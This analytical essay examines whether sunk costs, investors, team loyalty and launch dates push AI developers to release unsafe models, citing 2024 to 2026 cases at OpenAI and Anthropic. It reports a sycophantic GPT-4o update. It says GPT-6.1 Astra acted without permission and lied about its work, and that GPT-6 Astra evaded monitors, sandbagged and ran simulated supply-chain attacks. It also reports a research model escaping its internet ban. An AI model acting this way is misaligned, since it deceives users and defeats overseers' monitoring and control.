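Risk warnings are a weak guide to what a company will do. Companies include them partly to stop investors from later claiming they weren't warned, and lawyers have reason to list everything that might go wrong. The warnings may still make restraint easier. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", so they would have little reason to say a delay surprised them. But the same document also warned them about the dangers of its models, which gives the company some protection if it releases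 one that does harm.

thezvi thought that the S-1 played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. In his reading, the company would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The delays that Anthropic announced a month later went further than that, and according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delays in launching models "costly". He did not publish the cost, which makes it hard to tell how much revenue the company was willing to give up.

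### Two days of share prices

If investors punish restraint, a developer's shares should fall when it holds back a model. Two days in November 2026 seem to offer a test. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that many employees at both companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would put profit first. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price that morning. On 30 November, the company announced its delays, and its shares rose sharply.

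News agencies confirm both movements. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026), put the shares at $82.59 before the market opened on 24 November, down 5.8%. An Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45.

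Mills's article appeared at 5:45 a.m. New York time on the 24th, and Reuters was reporting the fall by 6:27, so the article could have contributed, but Reuters did not mention it. By the previous evening, the shares were already about 10% below their first day's close of $97.17. Reuters linked the slide to a wider selloff in technology stocks, although Anthropic also did not share in the market's strong recovery on 23 November. The Straits Times listed other worries, including rising interest rates, competition from cheaper models, and a filing the night before that showed Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold more than $280 million of shares. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, reported that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computers for AI, fell about 8% the same morning.

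The rise on 30 November may have had other causes. MSCI, whose stock indexes many investment funds copy, was due to add Anthropic at the close of trading that day. Those funds have to buy shares in a newly added company, and they often do so near the close. The shares were up about 7% at the opening, so more than half of the rise came later in the day. Nolan also described weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown, but investors may have taken them as a sign of a very capable model. Anyone who had read the S-1 already knew about the training delay, although the pause in releases was new.

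Even if the news did move the shares on both days, it isn't clear what investors were reacting to. On 24 November, they might have feared that Anthropic would hold back its best models, or that it would release them and cause a disaster. Only the first fear would mean that investors were punishing restraint. On 30 November, they might have welcomed a lower risk of disaster, or they might have thought that a company worried about theft must have something worth stealing. Amodei also called for rules that would slow the whole industry, which could make a delay less damaging to Anthropic.

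The shares were also too volatile for two days of trading to show much. They had traded for only six days before the announcement, and they rose about 16% between their low on 24 November and the close on 27 November with no announcement. By the earlier calculation, a simple six-week delay should lower the price by about 1%, which is too small to detect among movements of that size. A proper test would need many unexpected announcements from several developers, and it would subtract the movement in similar companies' shares on the same days. No such set of announcements exists yet. Google and Meta also have public shares, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so a delay to one AI model matters much less to their value.

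The two days count against the strong claim that investors reliably punish any developer that slows down. But they are little guide to what would happen if Anthropic withheld its best model for six months while OpenAI sold a better one. The slide in its valuation from August to October suggests that investors might be much less forgiving if restraint reduced growth.

### Who could resist the pressure

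Anthropic's founders can ignore a falling share price more easily than most chief executives. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objected that public shareholders would have "zero voice" in running the company. They can vote on ordinary matters, but the founders can use a single special share to outvote everyone else combined. An investor who wanted faster releases couldn't buy enough shares to replace the leadership. Google and Amazon hold shares without votes, and Amazon has no seat on the board.

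Anthropic's legal duty to consider the public benefit as well as profit also gives its directors a defence if investors complain about a delay. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this duty. If they did, the lower price would already account for some of the profit they might lose through restraint, and they would have less reason to feel cheated by a delay.

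However, the founders also own a great deal of Anthropic. The arrangement protects them both from other shareholders' impatience and from shareholders who want more caution, but it leaves their own financial interest in place. The people who approve a model's training are also still in charge when the company decides whether to release it. If the personal responsibility effect applies to them, their control of the company could make escalation worse.

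The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, should provide a more independent view. But thezvi pointed out that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Employees get votes on such matters largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A researcher who has given away most of her shares gains less personally from a release, though she may still want the shares to be worth more to the charity.

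thezvi regarded the trust as a good body for governing a company but not one designed for AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a harsher criticism. In that account, the trust and the board are opaque and open to investors' influence, at least one director the trust appointed has shown no visible concern with existential risk, and fundraising and competition shape decisions more than formal safety rules do. A trust that never publicly opposes management is hard to assess from outside, because it might be ineffective or it might never have needed to intervene.

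Suppliers can influence Anthropic without votes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped bring in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and they supply much of its computing power and sell competing models. Anthropic told investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. They may want new Claude models to sell to their cloud customers, and Anthropic depends on them too much to ignore that. No public evidence shows that any of them has pressed Anthropic to release a model against its judgement.

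The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors of the company that builds OpenAI's models. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to halt a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trust has no explicit power to stop a particular model.

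But the foundation has a financial interest too. It owned about 26% of the company at the time of the agreement. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a stake of that size would be worth more than $300 billion, although later share sales will have reduced the stake. The foundation pays for its charitable work from this wealth, so withholding a profitable model would also cost it money. At first, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board, which made them less likely to see a release differently from the executives they worked with.

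OpenAI's history also gives reason to doubt that formal control is enough. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which then had full legal authority over the company, dismissed Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The dispute was not about releasing a model, and the board had explained its decision poorly. Still, a safety committee that wanted to stop a major launch would face some of the same people, with far more money at stake.

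## How do team identity and release schedules bear on the decision?

The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 had money at stake, but many also seem to have identified with the company and its leader. People who see a project as part of themselves tend to resist bad news about it and may not pass it on, which can influence a release decision. A launch date can also leave too little time to find the bad news. Experiments support the effect of identity fairly well, but there is much less evidence on launch dates. Three OpenAI releases from 2024 and 2025 suggest what these pressures might look like at an AI developer, although competition or ordinary misjudgement explains each about as well.

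### Taking bad news personally

*Escalation of Commitment to an Ineffective Course of Action* (Brockner et al., 1986) linked escalation to feedback that threatens a person's identity. Suppose a horse dealer and a dentist each pay $5,000 for a horse that turns out to be lame. They lose the same amount, but only the dealer's professional skill is called into question, so he has more reason to keep paying vets in the hope of proving that he chose well. *Vicarious entrapment*, which draws on Brockner's work, describes the same sequence.

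Team identity can lead to self-justification even in people who had no part in the original decision. An engineer who joined a model's team halfway through did not approve the training, so the personal responsibility effect shouldn't apply to her. But if she has come to think of the model as hers, she may still feel that a failed safety test reflects on her work.

If a threatened self-image causes escalation, people who feel secure about themselves should escalate less. *The promise and peril of self-affirmation in de-escalating commitment* (2008) reports two studies in which people escalated less if they had high self-esteem or had just had a chance to affirm a value that mattered to them. In a third study, affirming a trait with little bearing on the decision, such as creativity, also reduced escalation, but affirming people's decision-making skill increased it. Praising a team's judgement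 shortly before a safety review might therefore increase escalation, though nobody has tested this at an AI company.

In *The Escalation of Commitment in Political Decision-Making Groups* (1996), Beth Dietz-Uhler had groups play town councils that were funding a failing project, and groups with a strong shared identity escalated their commitment more. *Sticking to our guns* (2006), by Jetten, Webley and colleagues, reported two experiments on a project that ran into growing difficulties over three phases. The researchers led some participants to think of themselves as group members and others as individuals. The group members stayed committed throughout, while the individuals lost faith in the project and gave it less money. Because the researchers created the difference in identity, these experiments are better evidence that group identity causes persistence than the observation that loyal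 teams often persist.

A sense of identity that researchers create in an experiment is presumably weaker than one that comes from a year's work on a model. Dustin Sleesman, who reviewed the wider research on escalation, told Delaware Public Media that a sense of identity "gets wrapped up into the project", and gave entrepreneurs as an example. But staff at AI companies also belong to professions with their own standards, and these experiments don't show which loyalty would be stronger.

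Identity may also make it less useful for a company to give the decision to somebody new. *Vicarious entrapment* argues that a person who feels psychologically close to the original decision-maker can take on that person's commitment. A colleague from the next team may feel this closeness, but an outsider probably won't.

### Bad news that does not reach the top

Executives can only act on problems they know about. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises research by Mark Keil and colleagues on how bad news about software projects fails to reach them. In the records of 56 experienced project managers, 60% of reports were biased, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so more than 40% of all reports made a project look better than it was. If a report passed through three managers who each made the project look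 better 40% of the time, it would reach the top without a favourable slant only about 22% of the time.

People were less likely to report a problem if they thought it was their fault or that they still had time to fix it. They were also less willing to tell the truth about a project that was the "brainchild" of a senior manager who had repeatedly championed it. One person said that telling an executive vice-president to stop such a project would be "career suicide". At a frontier AI company, the main model is often this kind of project for the chief executive.

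Reporting a problem late can do as much damage as not reporting it. Keil, Smith and colleagues observed in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* that senior managers often take weeks or months, and sometimes years, to become fully aware that a large project has gone wrong. The leading AI model typically stays in the lead for about seven weeks, so news that takes two months to reach senior managers may arrive after the launch.

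Executives may ignore warnings that reach them. Keil's group studied three failed Canadian software projects in which people had tried to warn those with the power to stop the work. In other studies, executives were more likely to ignore a warning if it did not come from someone with an official role in reporting problems, such as an auditor or risk manager, though auditors also complained that executives played down their warnings. More auditing did not reliably help. In some state government projects, staff responded to auditors' questions by hiding more, which made the auditors more suspicious and the staff more defensive.

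These findings may apply less well to AI safety tests than to software schedules. A project manager who reports a delay is usually admitting her own failure, whereas a safety tester who finds a dangerous capability has done her job well. The people most likely to soften bad news are therefore those who built the model or its safeguards. Safety teams also have an official role, and their warnings sometimes reach the chief executive directly, as they did before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

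People may also be more willing to speak up when silence could harm others. MIT Sloan Management Review reported that people with a stronger sense of personal morality were more willing to report bad news about a defective product that could harm others. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) varied how much damage would follow if a person kept quiet and how much wrongdoing that person had seen. Their model accounted for a significant part of people's reluctance to speak.

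### What a launch date does to testing

Once a company sets a launch date, its executives are more likely to ask whether a problem is serious enough to justify a delay than whether the model is safe enough to release. A doubt that would earlier have led to two more weeks of testing now has to justify breaking a promise, and the person who raises it may have to prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers felt they had to before the Challenger launch. This is partly rational, because a delay does more harm once customers and partners have made plans, but that harm has no bearing on how dangerous the model is.

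A fixed date can also prevent testers from finding the evidence that would justify a delay. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each week of testing has a 10% chance of finding it. Over 26 weeks, the chance of finding it rises to 94%. A clean result is also much weaker evidence of safety after a short test. If the company initially put the chance of such a flaw at 30%, one clean week lowers that only to 28%, but 26 clean weeks lower it to about 3%.

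In the earlier example of a risky project, training was worthwhile only if the company would stop more than a third of bad models. At this rate of discovery, the company would need at least four weeks of testing, even if its executives acted on every warning. It can shorten that by running more tests at once, but some work has to happen in order because testers use one week's results to decide what to try the next.

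HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, shows how badly a launch with a fixed date can go. The $630 million project had to open on 1 October 2013. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, consultants gave a clear warning in late March, and some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Officials were still changing some requirements less than two weeks before the opening, and the schedule left little time to test whether the parts worked together. Some lawmakers said Congress had heard as late as September that the project was on track. The site opened on schedule and worked very poorly for weeks. Researchers discuss the case because it failed so spectacularly, so it can't show how often fixed dates lead to bad launches.

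Deadlines may also encourage people to speak up. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which time urgency indirectly affected people's willingness to report bad news. The researchers suggested that managers could get more reports by stressing how little time remained to correct defects before delivery. This fits the finding that people keep quiet when they think they can still fix a problem themselves. A close launch date might therefore lead staff to report flaws they already know about, but make them less likely to find others.

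A public occasion does not always force a company to release something, either. OpenAI cancelled the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before a developer conference.

### GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a new model that would power ChatGPT. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal, three people with knowledge of the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic harm. The testers fit the tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

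OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three complained to the Post that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe, and had "basically failed at the process".

OpenAI denied cutting corners. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but said the company had carried out extensive internal and external tests. It had also held back some multimedia features at first to continue safety work on them. A member of the team that ran the tests said one week was enough to complete them, though he agreed the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

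The same team member said that in April he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed on a fallback plan. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said the team practised in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned its internal advisers that they would have little time to review the results.

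The date and the party suggest that OpenAI had committed itself before it knew the results, but a party is easy to cancel. The invitation is therefore better evidence that the leaders expected to launch than that they couldn't have changed their minds. The fallback plan is harder to interpret. It let OpenAI keep the launch date even if the newest version had bad results, but it also should have made it easier to reject that version honestly.

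OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition could explain the timing just as well. The leaders may also have had good reason to expect the model to pass, as many of the dismayed employees did. A short test is easier to defend when the chance of a dangerous flaw is 1% than when it is 30%. OpenAI's safety report, published in August 2024, rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which the company's rules allowed release. But that rating rests on the company's own tests, so it can't settle whether a week of testing was long enough.

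Two former employees described a wider problem. William Saunders, who resigned in February, before the launch, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a shipping date. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both complaints fit the argument about release dates. Neither man mentioned what any model had cost, and nothing in the Post's account suggests that past spending affected the decision.

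### Months to days in 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time further. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3, which OpenAI released five days after the Financial Times story. Testers also complained that they had too few resources and that the work was less thorough.

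TechBriefly relayed a claim that some of GPT-4's dangers were found only after two months of testing. If so, a test lasting a few days would probably have missed them, unless the methods had improved greatly.

The Financial Times also questioned which models OpenAI was testing. The company had committed to checking how dangerous a model could become if somebody trained it further for a harmful purpose, such as making a biological weapon. These checks require special data and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had done them only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model released earlier that year, included such results only for GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran some tests on unfinished versions of a model and then continued to develop it, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

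OpenAI replied that those versions were nearly identical to the finished models and that automated tests had made the process faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard requires the additional training tests. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

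The testers blamed competition. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* quotes one as saying of the technology that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". OpenAI had no close rival when it spent six months testing GPT-4, and the model led the field for almost a year after its release. By 2025, OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta and xAI, and a six-month wait could have made a new model obsolete.

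The cost of developing models also rose over those two years, so the fall in testing time fits a sunk-cost explanation too. But the two trends alone don't establish that explanation. It would help to compare an expensive model with a cheap one that faced the same competition at the same time, but the Financial Times story includes no such comparison. The release schedule may also have mattered, since OpenAI had shown o3 in public in December 2024 and customers were waiting for it. The figures don't measure how much work each tester did, and days of automated testing can cover what once took people weeks. Still, OpenAI had promised more time after GPT-4o, and testers made the same complaint a year later.

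### The April 2025 update

Later that month, OpenAI launched a sycophantic version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. The model tried too hard to please people, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what went wrong in the release decision. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them relied on it for very personal advice.

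The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal in reinforcement learning, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the favourable results despite the testers' vague doubts, a decision it later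 called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update was ready by the time the testers raised their doubts, and they would have had to give a good reason to stop it, which fits the research on commitment. They had no formal way to turn a feeling into a reason, much like the people in Keil's studies whose lack of an official role led executives to ignore their warnings.

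But ordinary misjudgement explains the launch at least as well. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, pointed out that odd behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down, and that a developer may have hundreds of other signals to consider. If testers feel that something is off in 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, and one update in ten is bad, then an update that feels off to them still has only a 23% chance of being bad. Launching it may be reasonable if the company can reverse the decision quickly, though OpenAI could also have delayed for a week with little harm.

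OpenAI also had little reason to feel committed to this update. It had already made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in less than a year, so one more was a small investment. It expected this one to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so it had no public date to meet. The previous version was still available, which made withdrawal easy. A new flagship model has none of these advantages, so the speed of this withdrawal is weak evidence that OpenAI would withdraw one as readily.

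A commercial incentive is harder to rule out. A test of whether users like a model also measures whether they are likely to keep using it, so a company can serve both its users' preferences and its own revenue without noticing any conflict. The account also comes from OpenAI itself, and a company may find it easier to admit to a blind spot than to commercial pressure.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and other measurements look good. If it keeps that promise, testers with a vague doubt will have the official standing they lacked in April.

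### Staff who want to stop

Loyalty to a group should strengthen members' commitment to whatever the group cares about. In the experiments, that was a failing project, but members of a safety team may care more about preventing harm than about any particular model. They might see a rushed release as a failure of their own work. This is an inference from the research on identity, though some AI company staff have behaved in ways consistent with it.

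In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public about risks. A staff letter in July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei wrote an essay in September with almost the same title, though the similarity alone doesn't show that the letter influenced him.

Mills's article of 24 November 2026, which reported employees' doubts, also describes an argument that went beyond single releases. Some of her sources thought researchers could solve the problem of controlling the most advanced models, while others thought companies should stop training new ones altogether. They said some models had learned to hide their reasoning or to give the people monitoring them a false account of it. Several employees felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks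 were.

The companies did not dispute these doubts in the replies Mills quoted. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its pretraining delay.

All of the sources for these doubts were unnamed, and some worked outside the two companies. The article can't show how many employees have the same doubts. More than two dozen people is a lot for a news story but a small fraction of those who work in AI, and people who fear a release have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who are content. But many employees own stock in their companies and could lose money if a release did not go ahead, which makes the warnings somewhat more credible.

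Mills also reported a debate over whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use. Staff might accept internal use more easily than abandoning a model, because their work would still have a purpose. But Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Business Today relayed researchers' warnings that even internal testing carries risks. A team could therefore remain attached to its model after a decision against release, and that attachment could make it harder to stop using the model inside the company.

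Anthropic announced its pause in general releases six days after the article appeared. Staff pressure may have contributed, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much.

Employees can also express their doubts by leaving, as Leike and Saunders did. A resignation may draw public attention to a problem, but it also removes someone who would have argued against the next release. If the people who worry most keep leaving, those who remain will find it easier to agree that a model is ready.

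## What has happened to trained models that fell short on safety?

Developers have held back trained models several times, sometimes just before a planned launch. But in nearly every case whose outcome is known, they released the same model or a closely related one within months. The table lists cases where a developer delayed, restricted, withdrew or stopped work on a model for safety reasons. It begins with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI partly withheld in 2019, when training such a model cost very little by today's standards.

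| Model | Date of decision | Stage reached | Problem | What the developer did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | February 2019 | Trained and announced | Possible use for mass-producing fake text | Published only a small version | Full release in November 2019 |
| The first Claude | Summer 2022 | Trained, in internal testing | Unknown dangers, and the risk of starting a race | Kept testing instead of launching | Release in March 2023 |
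| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Just before launch | Possible help with biological weapons | Delayed the launch for more tests | Release the same month, after reassuring results |
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | General release | Sycophancy | Withdrew it | Return to the previous version |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | July 2025 | About a week before launch | Untested dangers, and no way to recall it | Delayed the launch for more tests | Release on 5 August 2025 |
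| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Trained and tested | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Withheld it from the public | Release of a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | Post-training and testing | Possible Critical hacking ability | Paused part of the work | Release on 3 September, with new safeguards |
| Unnamed OpenAI research model | 20 September 2026 | In training | Got around a ban on internet access | Stopped the training run | Unknown |
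| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Tested, weeks from launch | Deception and unauthorised action | Cancelled the release | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Unnamed Anthropic models | Disclosed 30 November 2026 | On their way to launch | Weak safeguards against misuse | Paused general release | Unknown in early December |
| One Anthropic frontier model | Disclosed 30 November 2026 | Before full use by staff | Unfinished testing | Delayed full internal deployment | Unknown in early December |

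### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet its new, stricter controls. It released Astra 27 days after the announcement, which is more than half the time a leading model typically stays in the lead.

People could use OpenAI's Astra to attack computer systems, and Astra could also attack systems that nobody had told it to touch. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of test prompts designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky.

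A refusal rate of 91.5% alone would not stop a determined attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once slightly more than half the time. OpenAI therefore also used programs that look for signs of misuse, including some that compare separate conversations, and limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

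To limit harm from Astra's own actions, OpenAI added monitors that check the model's reasoning and behaviour and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the monitors run whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, which takes a lot of computing power. Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and required new models to pass an alignment test before staff could use them.

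Most of OpenAI's test results were encouraging. One test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

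But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide. Even so, the new monitors depend partly on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI released Astra knowing that this reasoning had become less informative.

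The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) put the rates at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's hacking filters, which might have stopped them in ordinary use, were off. But the institute ranked the two models in the opposite order to OpenAI, and it published the result on 28 September, when Astra was already on sale.

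OpenAI seems to have done more than reinterpret bad news. It spent several weeks and a good deal of computing on the safeguards, and restricting the most dangerous abilities is a compromise an unbiased company might also have chosen. However, OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that leaves plenty of room for judgement. An executive who had hoped to release Astra all along could have been too easily satisfied, and we can't rule that out from the public record.

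### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI dropped its plan to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users about its work.

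According to Mint, Jain also said that a model that gives up when a task becomes difficult is less useful, but that making it more persistent can conflict with keeping it within its limits. If so, OpenAI couldn't have fixed the fault just by adding a filter before launch, and might have had to give up some of the improvement that made GPT-6.1 worth releasing.

This case is the best evidence that developers can bring themselves to shelve a finished model. OpenAI had paid for the training, the launch was weeks away, and its annual developer conference was the next day. The completion effect should also have been strong, since little work remained apart from the launch. OpenAI still refused to release the model because of its behaviour, although no new regulation or court order forced it to.

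But OpenAI probably lost fairly little by not releasing GPT-6.1. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra and had launched another model, GPT-6 Sol, on 22 September, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Customers waiting for a better Astra could keep using the old one. The old version was also more honest than GPT-6.1, so launching GPT-6.1 would have replaced it with a model that behaved worse.

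The fault would also have harmed paying customers, since a company that uses an AI agent to write software doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then lie about the result. When customers suffer much of the harm, a developer has a commercial reason to hold the model back. Astra's hacking ability, by contrast, could harm people who had never dealt with OpenAI, and OpenAI released Astra with restrictions instead of holding it back for longer. Two decisions can't establish a pattern, but they are consistent with a company that responds more readily to harm that will cost it money.

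The timing also made a launch riskier. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot during training. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and much other work with its most capable models. Releasing GPT-6.1, a deceptive model, a week or so later would have been hard to explain, even though it was not the model involved.

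OpenAI presumably lost some of the post-training specific to GPT-6.1, along with launch preparations and a few weeks of extra sales. But it may have kept the base model, which was the most expensive part.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. Its name suggests that it shares a base model with GPT-6.1, but neither Mint's report of the cancellation nor Bloomberg's (2026) account of the launch settles this. Pretraining a frontier model usually takes months, and OpenAI had paused training for part of those 50 days, so GPT-6.2 probably came from a base model that already existed in September, though not necessarily the one used for GPT-6.1.

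The original plan was to launch in October, 17 to 47 days before GPT-6.2 came out, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for an improved Astra. If the new version fixes the faults, OpenAI gave up some sales in exchange for a better product. Bloomberg reported that GPT-6.2 followed users' directions for documents more closely and beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. Bloomberg gave no comparable result for deception or unauthorised action, the two problems that had stopped the launch of GPT-6.1.

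Press reports differed on whether OpenAI had abandoned GPT-6.1 or only postponed it. Rai described the release as shelved, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI did not release that version in October, but customers got the next version of the same product before the end of November.

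### A model that nobody could recall

OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, which it could do because the model ran on its own computers. It would not be able to withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, copy them and change how the model behaves. On 11 July 2025, about a week before OpenAI was due to release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, Sam Altman postponed the release, which the company had already delayed once. He said the company needed to run more safety tests and that nobody could pull the weights back once they were out.

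Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would eventually do $1 billion of harm. If the developer can withdraw the model after a tenth of that harm, the expected loss is $5 million. If the developer has released the weights and can't withdraw the model, the expected loss is $50 million. A $20 million delay that is certain to find the flaw is worth it only for the open-weight model.

OpenAI released the model on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, it trained a version of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do. It concluded that even this version did not reach the High level in its safety framework. Less than four months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI ran this kind of test only on older, less capable models, so the company tested this model more carefully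 than it had been testing others.

The delay cost OpenAI little in direct sales, because it was giving the model away. OpenAI may also have wanted to improve its model before people compared it with Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on the same day as Altman's announcement. But the extra tests suggest that safety was at least part of the reason for the delay, and the case gives some support to the idea that executives take more care when they can't undo a decision.

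### Anthropic's unreleased models

Anthropic's first case is the hardest to explain by the availability of a convenient replacement. In the summer of 2022, the company had about 50 employees and had just finished training the first Claude. Dario Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, but he chose to continue internal safety testing because he worried about what the model might do and wanted to avoid setting off a race to build more powerful ones. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway.

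TIME estimated that holding Claude back had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected that the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut". The company had no older model to sell while it waited, and it held Claude back for more than three months after ChatGPT appeared. One of its main reasons for waiting was to prevent a race, but waiting could no longer do that by the time it released Claude in March 2023.

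The first Claude is therefore a better example of costly restraint than GPT-6.1. But it came from a young company with few customers, far smaller computing bills and no public shareholders. Nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be, either, so the billions at stake were less clear to Amodei then than they are now.

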